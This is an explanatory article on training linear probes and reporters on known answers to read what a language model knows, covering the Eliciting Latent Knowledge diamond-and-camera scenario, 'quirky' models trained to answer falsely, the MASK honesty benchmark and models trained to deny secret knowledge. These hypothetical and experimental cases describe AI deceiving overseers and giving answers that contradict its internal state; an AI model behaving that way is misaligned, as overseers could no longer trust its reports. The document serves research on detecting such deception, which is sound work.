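# Training probes and reporters on known answers to reveal what an AI model knows

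## What is a reporter, and where do known answers come from?

A reporter is a system trained to answer questions from an AI model's internal state rather than from the model's replies. To build one, researchers gather cases where they already know the right answer, record the numbers the model computes on each case, and train the reporter, usually a very small system, to turn those numbers into the answer. They then use it on cases where nobody can check the answer. The approach assumes that a model can hold information that its replies leave out or contradict, and that training on known answers teaches the reporter to find it.

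The most common way to find out what a model knows is some version of asking it, according to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from a non-profit AI research group. This is reasonable in some contexts, but it becomes dangerous with a model that has picked up deceptive behaviour, whether through deliberate training or spontaneously.

### From text to activations

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model from the company Anthropic, predicts "Austin" after the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the steps between prompt and answer. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists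 then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes what has gathered at that position. Both steps work by addition. If $h_\ell$ stands for the list at one position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell .$$

After the top layer, a last matrix of weights converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The list at a given layer and position is an *activation*, also called a representation or a hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

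In the Dallas prompt, the list at the word "is" starts out as little more than a code for "is", and by the top of the stack it must favour "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found Texas in between. They identified groups of internal features for Dallas, Texas and the idea of a capital. When they damped the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so this is a simple example of a model using information it never states. The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The researchers found that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this example is a favourable one.

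### How an answer can depart from the activations

"Texas" goes unsaid because nobody asked for it. The more troubling case is a model whose output contradicts what it has computed. Ordinary training can produce this, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, explain. A model that learns by imitating human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Yet truth is a useful thing to track in many tasks, so the same training can leave a representation of it inside. (Their own method looks for that representation without any labelled answers.)

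Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such a model on purpose. They trained it to label sums true or false, with a name in each prompt. It learned to label them correctly when the name was Alice, but when the name was Bob, it learned to call a sum true only if the stated result equalled the correct total with its first digit raised by one. With Bob in the prompt, it should therefore label "23 + 14 = 47" true and "23 + 14 = 37" false. It is hard to see how a model could follow Bob's rule on unfamiliar sums without first working out something close to 37. If it does work that out, the correct total should be somewhere in the activations even when the output contradicts it.

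### Probes, labels and reporters

The simplest tool for looking is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, for networks that classify images. For a yes-or-no property it comes down to one line:

$$s = w \cdot h + b .$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and a high score $s$ counts as "yes". A probe that reads an activation of 4,096 numbers therefore has 4,097 adjustable parameters, while a large model has billions. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training the probe does not change the model.

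A linear probe measures whether a layer holds information in a form that a simple rule can use, which is narrower than whether the information is there at all. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, misclassified 99% of images at the input and 31% near the top, although no layer can add information about the picture that the layer below lacked. The later layers rearrange the information until a simple rule can use it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person facing the lion could use only the photograph. A linear probe may therefore fail because the information is absent or because it is in a form the probe cannot use.

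To train a probe, researchers attach an answer, called a *label*, to each example. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the model and of what an observer would guess. A label is only as reliable as its source, so if an annotator marks a false statement true, the probe trains on that mistake.

The word *reporter* comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show under each plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans would tamper with the camera, and a predictor that correctly forecasts the doctored picture must in some sense have registered the tampering. The report therefore proposes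 adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple scenarios they fully understood, but most of the report argues that this training may instead teach it to give the answer people would believe. A reporter can be any size. Probes are the smallest kind, and some recent reporters are whole language models that take in activations and answer in words.

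### Scoring a probe by hand

Most results on probes come as an *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve matters less than what the area means, which Google's *Classification*, a guide for developers, gives as a probability: pick one true case and one false case at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the true one has the higher score. Suppose a probe scores six sums, three of them correct and three wrong in Bob's way. (The scores are invented.)

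| Rank | Statement | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 + 14 = 37 | true | 2.1 |
| 2 | 42 + 31 = 73 | true | 1.4 |
| 3 | 35 + 22 = 67 | false | 0.9 |
| 4 | 58 + 27 = 85 | true | 0.3 |
| 5 | 61 + 18 = 89 | false | −0.6 |
| 6 | 46 + 13 = 69 | false | −1.7 |

Three true statements and three false ones make nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statements at ranks 1 and 2 score higher than all three false ones. The true statement at rank 4 scores higher than two false ones but lower than "35 + 22 = 67". The true statement therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Random scores would average 0.5. A value near 0 is also informative, because it means that the probe's order is almost perfectly backwards and reversing its answers would make it nearly perfect.

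AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". Adding 5 to every score in the table would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. But if every score above zero counts as "true", all six statements would now be labeled true, and accuracy would drop from five in six to three in six.

A real model fails in this way. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each problem's candidate conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and half contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200. A linear probe, tested on logical structures left out of its training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Probes on the first few layers scored between 0.50 and 0.60, rising to about 0.95 by layer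 16.

Villuri and colleagues also looked at the gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO", which requires no probe. That gap alone ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, which suggests that the model was not hiding what it knew. Accuracy was only 50% because every gap fell on the "YES" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold, with one number fitted on other structures, raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the gap shrank to 0.008. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for everyday error-spotting, where adding activations to what the output already revealed improved AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 across two models and two tasks. If probes are worth the trouble, it is mostly when the output, including the scores behind it, is no longer a good guide to what the model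 knows.

### Where known answers come from

The simplest source of known answers is questions that people can check themselves, such as sums or state capitals. These questions are plentiful and easy to produce, but people don't need a reporter to answer them.

A simulator or a game can supply known answers in bulk, because the program that generates each case also records its true state. This doesn't guarantee that the model knows those answers. Villuri and colleagues wrote a program in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model must judge a claim about where it ends up. Each false claim was the true endpoint of some other path, so the claim alone didn't reveal whether it was true, and a control probe that saw only the claim scored exactly 0.500. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.70 on paths of two or three steps but only 0.58 on long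 paths. The labels were perfect in both cases, so the most natural reading is that the model had worked out less of the route on long paths.

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by planting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 300 conversations in which it gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. They trained another on 500 first-person questions, on topics such as health, with answers that suited a user of one particular gender, plus examples in which the model denied knowing the user's gender. The training data never stated either secret, so the models had to infer it. The researchers then confirmed that the training had worked. When invited to hint at any word it liked, the first model tended to choose its secret word. They also mixed in ten times as much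 unrelated chat, because a small, narrow training set can leave artificial traces in the activations and make tools that read them look better than they are. Planted knowledge may still differ from ordinary knowledge, since a model may not store a fact learned from a few hundred examples the same way as one absorbed from millions of documents.

Mallen and colleagues also planted something in their models, in this case a rule for giving wrong answers. They made 96 models from 12 datasets and 8 base models, and for every question they had both the correct answer and the answer Bob's rule would produce.

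### Truth, representation, output and belief

It is easy to confuse what is true, what the model represents, what it outputs, and what a human judge would believe given the same evidence. These can differ from one another in various ways.

| Case | True | Represented | Output | A judge would believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered camera | the diamond is gone | the tampering | a picture of the diamond | the diamond is safe |
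| "23 + 14 = 47", Bob's prompt | the sum is wrong | probably the correct total | "True" | the sum is wrong |
| Ant on a long path | an exact endpoint | very little | close to a guess | the endpoint, after tracing the moves |

A person would be fooled only in the first row, which is the case the 2021 report focuses on. In the last row, the model does not know the answer, so it has nothing to conceal.

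In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. For each of 1,500 factual propositions, they pressured models to say something false, then asked about the same proposition neutrally to establish what the models believed. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60), so anyone who used accuracy to measure honesty would have got the trend backwards. But the benchmark still infers belief from a model's answers, so a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would be counted as honest but mistaken. A reporter is meant to measure belief without assuming that the model answers honestly.

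Some properties are better candidates for this than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model decides from whether its output is correct. The model decides whether to refuse a question or make up an answer, so its activations must encode that decision somewhere. Correctness also depends on the world, and a model need not represent it. Activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. Whether a model knows the answer does seem to be readable from its activations. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe halfway through the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 distinguished known questions from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.953 before the model had produced any tokens, although that test left out the borderline questions.

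### The two shifts

A reporter trains in one kind of situation and works in another. Mallen and colleagues single out two differences that it has to survive.

One is the move from easy questions to hard ones, since people can label only the questions they can check and want the reporter for the rest. This is hard to study directly because there is no answer key for questions that no expert can answer. Researchers instead use questions that are harder by some measure but whose answers they know. Mallen and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number for sums, and by how small the city was for questions about cities. They trained on the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested on the hardest quarter.

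The other move is from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe trained there could track either and score equally well. In Bob's prompts, the two differ on questions where he and Alice disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the truth, and an AUROC of 0 means it tracks the model's output. The most demanding test combines both moves by training the probe on Alice's easy questions and testing it on Bob's hard ones.

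Mallen and colleagues point out that an imperfect reporter can still be useful, even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or the human annotators, as long as it makes mistakes on different questions.

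## How is a probe trained on labelled activations?

Fitting a linear probe takes only standard statistics and can work with a few hundred labelled examples. The harder parts are choosing which statements to use and which activations to record, and checking afterwards whether a high score comes from something the model has computed.

### Collecting statements and recording activations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. They used simple, uncontroversial facts that their models, from Meta's Llama 2 family, very likely knew, because a probe can't find knowledge the model lacks. In these statements, true sentences also tend to be likely text (a correlation of 0.85), so a probe could track likelihood instead of truth. They therefore also wrote negated versions, which reverse the pattern.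 For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B rates "France" as the most likely country, which makes the sentence false.

The next choice is which token to read. A 12-token statement passing through 32 layers produces 384 activations, and most probes read one of them. To find a good position, Marks and Tegmark used *patching*, copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. They asked Llama 2 13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, asked again with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time. Activations at the city name moved the answer towards "TRUE", probably because they encode which city it is. So did activations at the end of the prompt, which encode the word the model is about to produce. Activations at the last word of the statement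 and the full stop after it also had an effect, and the model seems to store there whether the whole statement is true. They trained their probes at the full stop. At the last word, activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, with sentences ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

Other researchers choose differently. Mallen and colleagues read the last token of the prompt for their basic probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a linear probe that scores every token and takes the average:

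$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j .$$

Because the probe is linear, averaging its scores across tokens gives the same result as averaging the activations first and scoring the average. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight tokens.

Running the model once on each statement produces a table with one row of activation values per statement and a label beside each row. Tsatsos then standardises each column by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no column dominates just because its values are large.

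Some labelled activations must be kept out of training to test the probe. Choosing them at random can make the test too easy. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests, using prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" A random split would have put "kill" prompts in both the training and test sets, so Tsatsos sorted the 450 prompts into eight groups by type of alarming wording. Each group served once as the test set for a probe trained on the other seven.

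### Three ways to fit the weights

All three common methods produce a probe with a score $s = w \cdot h + b$, but they set the weights $w$ differently.

*Logistic regression* converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and searches for the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The sum grows when the probe gives the right label a low probability. The last term, the *L2 penalty*, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it keeps the weights small. Mallen and colleagues fixed the penalty at 0.001. Some restraint is necessary because a probe often has more weights than examples. With 450 prompts and 4,096 columns, a linear rule can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned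 them by tossing a coin.

*Difference-in-means* involves no search at all. The weights are the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

*Linear discriminant analysis*, or LDA, starts from the same difference and corrects it:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix among statements with the same label. It records how much each column varies and which columns vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes.

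Estimating the correction takes many examples, because $\Sigma$ has about 4.7 million distinct entries for an activation of 3,072 numbers. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) fitted LDA to activations from Llama 3.2 3B and got a test AUROC of 0.557 with 20,000 examples and 0.610 with 1.22 million.

### A worked example in two dimensions

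Suppose an activation has only two numbers. One follows truth, and the other follows the length of the sentence, which has nothing to do with truth. (The values are invented.)

| Statement | Truth number | Length number | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | true |
| B | 3 | 2 | true |
| C | 2 | 0 | false |
| D | 0 | 8 | false |

The true statements average (4, 6) and the false ones average (1, 4), so the difference-in-means direction is (3, 2). If the threshold goes halfway between the two averages, at (2.5, 5), the score is

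$$s = 3 \times \text{truth} + 2 \times \text{length} - 17.5 .$$

A new statement at (4, 7) scores 12 + 14 − 17.5 = 8.5, and the probe correctly classifies it as true. But a short true statement at (4, 1) scores −3.5, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe also misclassifies statement B, which scores −4.5, even though B was in the training data.

The true sentences happened to be longer by 2 on average. Lengths within each class lie 4 above or below the class average, so with two sentences per class, a gap of 2 could easily be due to chance. Difference-in-means uses the full gap anyway, without adjusting for the spread within each class.

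LDA also accounts for the spread within each class. There, the truth number differs from its average by 1 and the length number by 4, which gives variances of 1 and 16. Across the four statements, these differences are uncorrelated, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the weights by 1 and 16. The new direction is (3, 0.125), and the score is $3 \times \text{truth} + 0.125 \times \text{length} - 8.125$. The short true statement now scores 4, so it is classified correctly, as are all four training statements.

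More data would also help, because a chance difference in length between true and false sentences shrinks as the sample grows. But if true sentences were systematically longer in the training set, more data would not close the gap, and LDA would only reduce its influence.

Something similar happens in real activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared the directions that difference-in-means and logistic regression found for predicting whether Qwen3 1.7B would refuse a question or make up an answer. The two directions were 63° apart. The difference-in-means direction ran along an axis on which the activations varied widely anyway, and it also reflected the question's topic and how recent its subject was.

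Difference-in-means can still outperform LDA, depending on the data. The LDA correction depends on how activations vary in the training data, and they may vary differently elsewhere, which is why Marks and Tegmark apply it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training ones. With Qwen 2.5 3B, Bhandari and colleagues found that difference-in-means scored 0.541 and LDA 0.696 on validation questions from the training source. On a different set of questions, about obscure entities, difference-in-means scored 0.672 and LDA 0.595. LDA did better in most of their other comparisons.

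### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* gives the probe two activations for each question. The researcher writes the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", runs the model on both versions, and records an activation from each, $h^+$ and $h^-$. One version must be true and the other false. Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every $h^+$ and the average "No" activation from every $h^-$. Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the two would be the answer word.

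To train with labels, researchers concatenate the two lists, which means placing one after the other. Two activations of 4,096 numbers become a single row of 8,192, and the score becomes

$$s = w^+ \cdot h^+ + w^- \cdot h^- + b .$$

The label is 1 if "Yes" is the right answer. If $w^-$ is exactly $-w^+$, the score depends only on $h^+ - h^-$, so anything the two versions share, such as the question's subject or length, cancels out. The fitted weights can follow this pattern but don't have to. Logistic regression on concatenated pairs averaged 83.7% accuracy across five models in tests by Burns and colleagues, who used it as a ceiling for their own method, which uses no labels. It was also the best method overall on the quirky models that Mallen and colleagues built.

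Contrast pairs double the number of model runs and make the model process an answer it may never have produced on its own. Mallen and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning never covered the position after the answer, so a probe trained on contrast pairs relies on the model behaving sensibly at that position.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe on every layer and then pick one. Picking the layer that scores best on the test data would overstate the probe's accuracy, because the highest of several dozen scores is partly due to luck. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups, and Bhandari and colleagues used a separate validation set.

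Mallen and colleagues had a further worry. They wanted the probe to work on prompts where the model answers falsely, and the layer with the highest score on truthful prompts might not be the best one for that. They proposed the *Earliest Informative Layer* rule. A layer $l$ counts as informative if

$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\big(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5\big),$$

where both values come from held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. The rule selects the earliest informative layer. (If no layer qualifies, which happens only when even the best scores below 0.5, it selects the middle one.)

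Suppose probes have AUROCs of 0.58 at layer 4, 0.79 at layer 8, 0.89 at layer 12, 0.90 at layers 16 and 20, and 0.88 at layer 24. The best score is 0.40 above chance, and 95% of 0.40 is 0.38, so the cut-off is 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88. Layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 pass, and the rule selects layer 12, the earliest of these. Its AUROC is 0.01 below the best on familiar data, but it may lose less on unfamiliar data.

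The reason for this rule is that late layers prepare the output, so a probe trained there on truthful prompts may track the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on later layers sometimes did this, while probes on middle layers more often kept tracking the truth. The truth signal may also fade in later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Bürger and colleagues in which the middle layers of small models such as Llama 3 8B best predicted whether a statement was true. Later layers had either lost the information or no longer held it in a linear form.

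Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, offers some evidence for this explanation. GPT-J is a 28-layer model that predicts the next token. When Roger added a distracting phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, probes trained without labels became much less accurate on the last layer but lost less accuracy eight layers earlier. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which generates the answer. Roger probed the encoder and found that its last layer worked best. Roger suggests that GPT-J builds up abstractions and then uses them up when it predicts a token, but calls this speculative and acknowledges that it doesn't explain why logistic regression with labels still did well on GPT-J's last layer.

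The best depth also depends on what the probe is trained to detect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, correctness was easiest to read in the middle of Qwen3 1.7B, but refusal was easiest to read at the last layer. That fits the explanation, since a refusal is a choice about the words that come next.

### Checking where the score comes from

A probe can reach a high score by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. Then they made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "dog", for instance, had the same meaningless label wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task,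 so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

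The probes score about the same on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. This is a strong reason to keep probes simple.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy comes entirely from the probe. An activation may make a word's identity easy to read, which makes memorising the labels easy for any probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control labels are unlike linguistic labels, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a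 control task.

This kind of control still works if researchers adapt it to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Copying activations from early steps worked more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes on the layers of main interest outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

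Another baseline is a linear probe with random weights, which needs no training. Roger found that such probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of this comes from a rule, used in the original study of the method, that reverses a probe's answers if it scores below 50%. The rest suggests that many directions in an activation carry some information about the answer. Mallen and colleagues also tested random directions, choosing the sign on the training data, and found that fairly accurate ones were not rare. A score of 80% on such a dataset is therefore much less impressive than it seems when compared with 50%.

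A text-only baseline is often the most revealing. Tsatsos trained the same kind of classifier on counts of words and short letter sequences, with no access to the model. The probes beat this baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC where safe and unsafe prompts shared alarming words, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, so they had partly learned how harmful requests sound. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports an even narrower gap for probes that detect flattering agreement with the user. On Gemma 3 12B, word counts alone came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe.

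Researchers can also design the data so that a probe can't rely on superficial features of the text. Bhandari and colleagues took correct and incorrect answers that a model had written, added "True" or "False" to each, and used a probe to predict whether the added word was right. They used equal numbers of all four combinations, so neither the added word nor the length or style of the answer can predict the label on its own. The probe has to combine the word with some information about whether the answer is correct.

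### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Even a probe that passes these checks may read information that the model never uses. To test this, researchers change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and then intervened on statements about Spanish words. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the activations would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. They then measured the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE". If the average difference is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and adding the direction moves the average for false statements to +0.3, the effect is the shift of 0.9 divided by the full distance of 1.2, or 0.75.

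In Llama 2 13B, adding the logistic regression direction to false statements had an effect of 0.13, and subtracting it from true ones had an effect of 0.19. The difference-in-means direction had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that when another feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. This helps it separate the classes, which is its purpose, but moves it away from the direction that represents truth. In Llama 2 70B the two methods were much closer, with effects of 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for difference-in-means.

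Mallen and colleagues tested this with a reflection, which moves an activation to the mirror-image position on the other side of the average $\mu$:

$$h' = h - 2\big((h - \mu)\cdot w\big)\,w ,$$

where $w$ has length 1. Difference-in-means directions again changed the model's answers considerably more than those from logistic regression or LDA.

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose that the model reads some concept from its activations with a linear rule whose weights, $\beta$, nobody knows. The concept may differ from the one in the researcher's labels, perhaps because the labels contain human misconceptions. Belrose assumes only that the model's rule predicts those labels better than a constant guess would. It follows that

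$$\beta \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) > 0 .$$

If this product were zero or negative, the rule would score true cases no higher on average than false ones, and under the usual measures of error it could not beat a constant guess. So for any $\beta$ that does beat a constant guess, adding the difference-in-means direction raises the model's score for the concept. Other directions can lower it. In the two-dimensional example, a model might use the weights (−1, 2), which predict the labels slightly better than chance. Moving by the difference-in-means direction (3, 2) raises that model's score by 1 (−3 + 4 = 1). Moving by the LDA direction (3, 0.125) lowers it by 2.75 (−3 + 0.25 = −2.75), even though LDA was the better classifier.

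The theorem guarantees the sign of the change, but not that the concept is truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-in-means direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely. This direction classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet intervening with it in Llama 2 13B had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. The intervention may have worked because likelihood and truth are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements. A successful intervention therefore doesn't establish what a direction represents.

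It may not show how much of the model's behaviour the direction controls, either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* took 30 questions that Qwen3 1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the activations towards refusal. When the push was slightly smaller than the activation itself, 97% of the answers began like a refusal, typically with "As", but only 30% were refusals. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. Yet forcing the model to begin with one of those openings, without changing any activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction therefore controlled the opening, and the refusals followed from the opening. Pushing along the direction for correctness had no comparable effect, because a model can always begin a refusal but can give a right answer only if it has the fact.

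## What can probes recover when the whole state of the world is known?

A program that runs a game can give a probe dozens of labels per example, one for every object after every step, whereas a list of true and false statements gives only one. Since at least 2021, researchers have used such programs to test whether models trained only on text keep track of the situation the text describes.

### Beakers and chests

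*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied two early language models, BART and T5, in two small worlds. In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them, so the reader has to work out what each beaker holds at the end. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned each model to continue these texts, froze it, and trained a linear probe to predict whether propositions such as "the chest is open" were true.

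For Alchemy, the probe read the activations at the words that first described a beaker. Those activations can reflect later events because BART and T5 process the whole input in both directions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every proposition right, either about one object (or pair of objects) or about the whole world.

| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
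|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The 75.5% for single beakers is a modest result, since most beakers end as they began and a random network scores 64.9%. The whole-state scores are further above their baselines, but even the best probe recovered only about half of the TextWorld states. Most of what the probes recovered came from the models' general training. T5 scored 74.1% on single beakers without fine-tuning on Alchemy, while networks trained on Alchemy alone scored 62.8%.

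To test whether the models used this information, the researchers wrote two versions of a story, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. They then copied the second beaker's activations from the second version into the first, to represent both beakers as empty, a state neither text described. The next instruction T5 generated was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original versions.

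The 2022 thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* evaluated models on Alchemy through their predictions instead of a probe and got contrary results. Adding the true state to the training data also significantly improved a model's state prediction, which suggests that ordinary training had not already taught it to track the beakers well.

### Othello-GPT

Board games make a cleaner test. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess because its rules are simple and the exact state is always available. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times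 during a game, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

Their model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a string of tokens such as "A4", with no board, no rules and no hint that A4 is next to A5. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one of the four opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

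The researchers then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer for each:

| Probe | Model trained on random games | Model trained on championship games | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Non-linear | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained models than on an untrained one. The non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, recovered almost the entire board. It couldn't have been computing the board by itself, because it did badly on the untrained model.

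An editing test showed that the represented board affected the model's moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the model had a board representation and that it was "nonlinear in an essential way".

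### Black and white, or mine and yours?

That last conclusion was wrong because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" (the discs of the player whose turn it is) and "yours" (the opponent's discs). The accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the non-linear probe's 98.7%.

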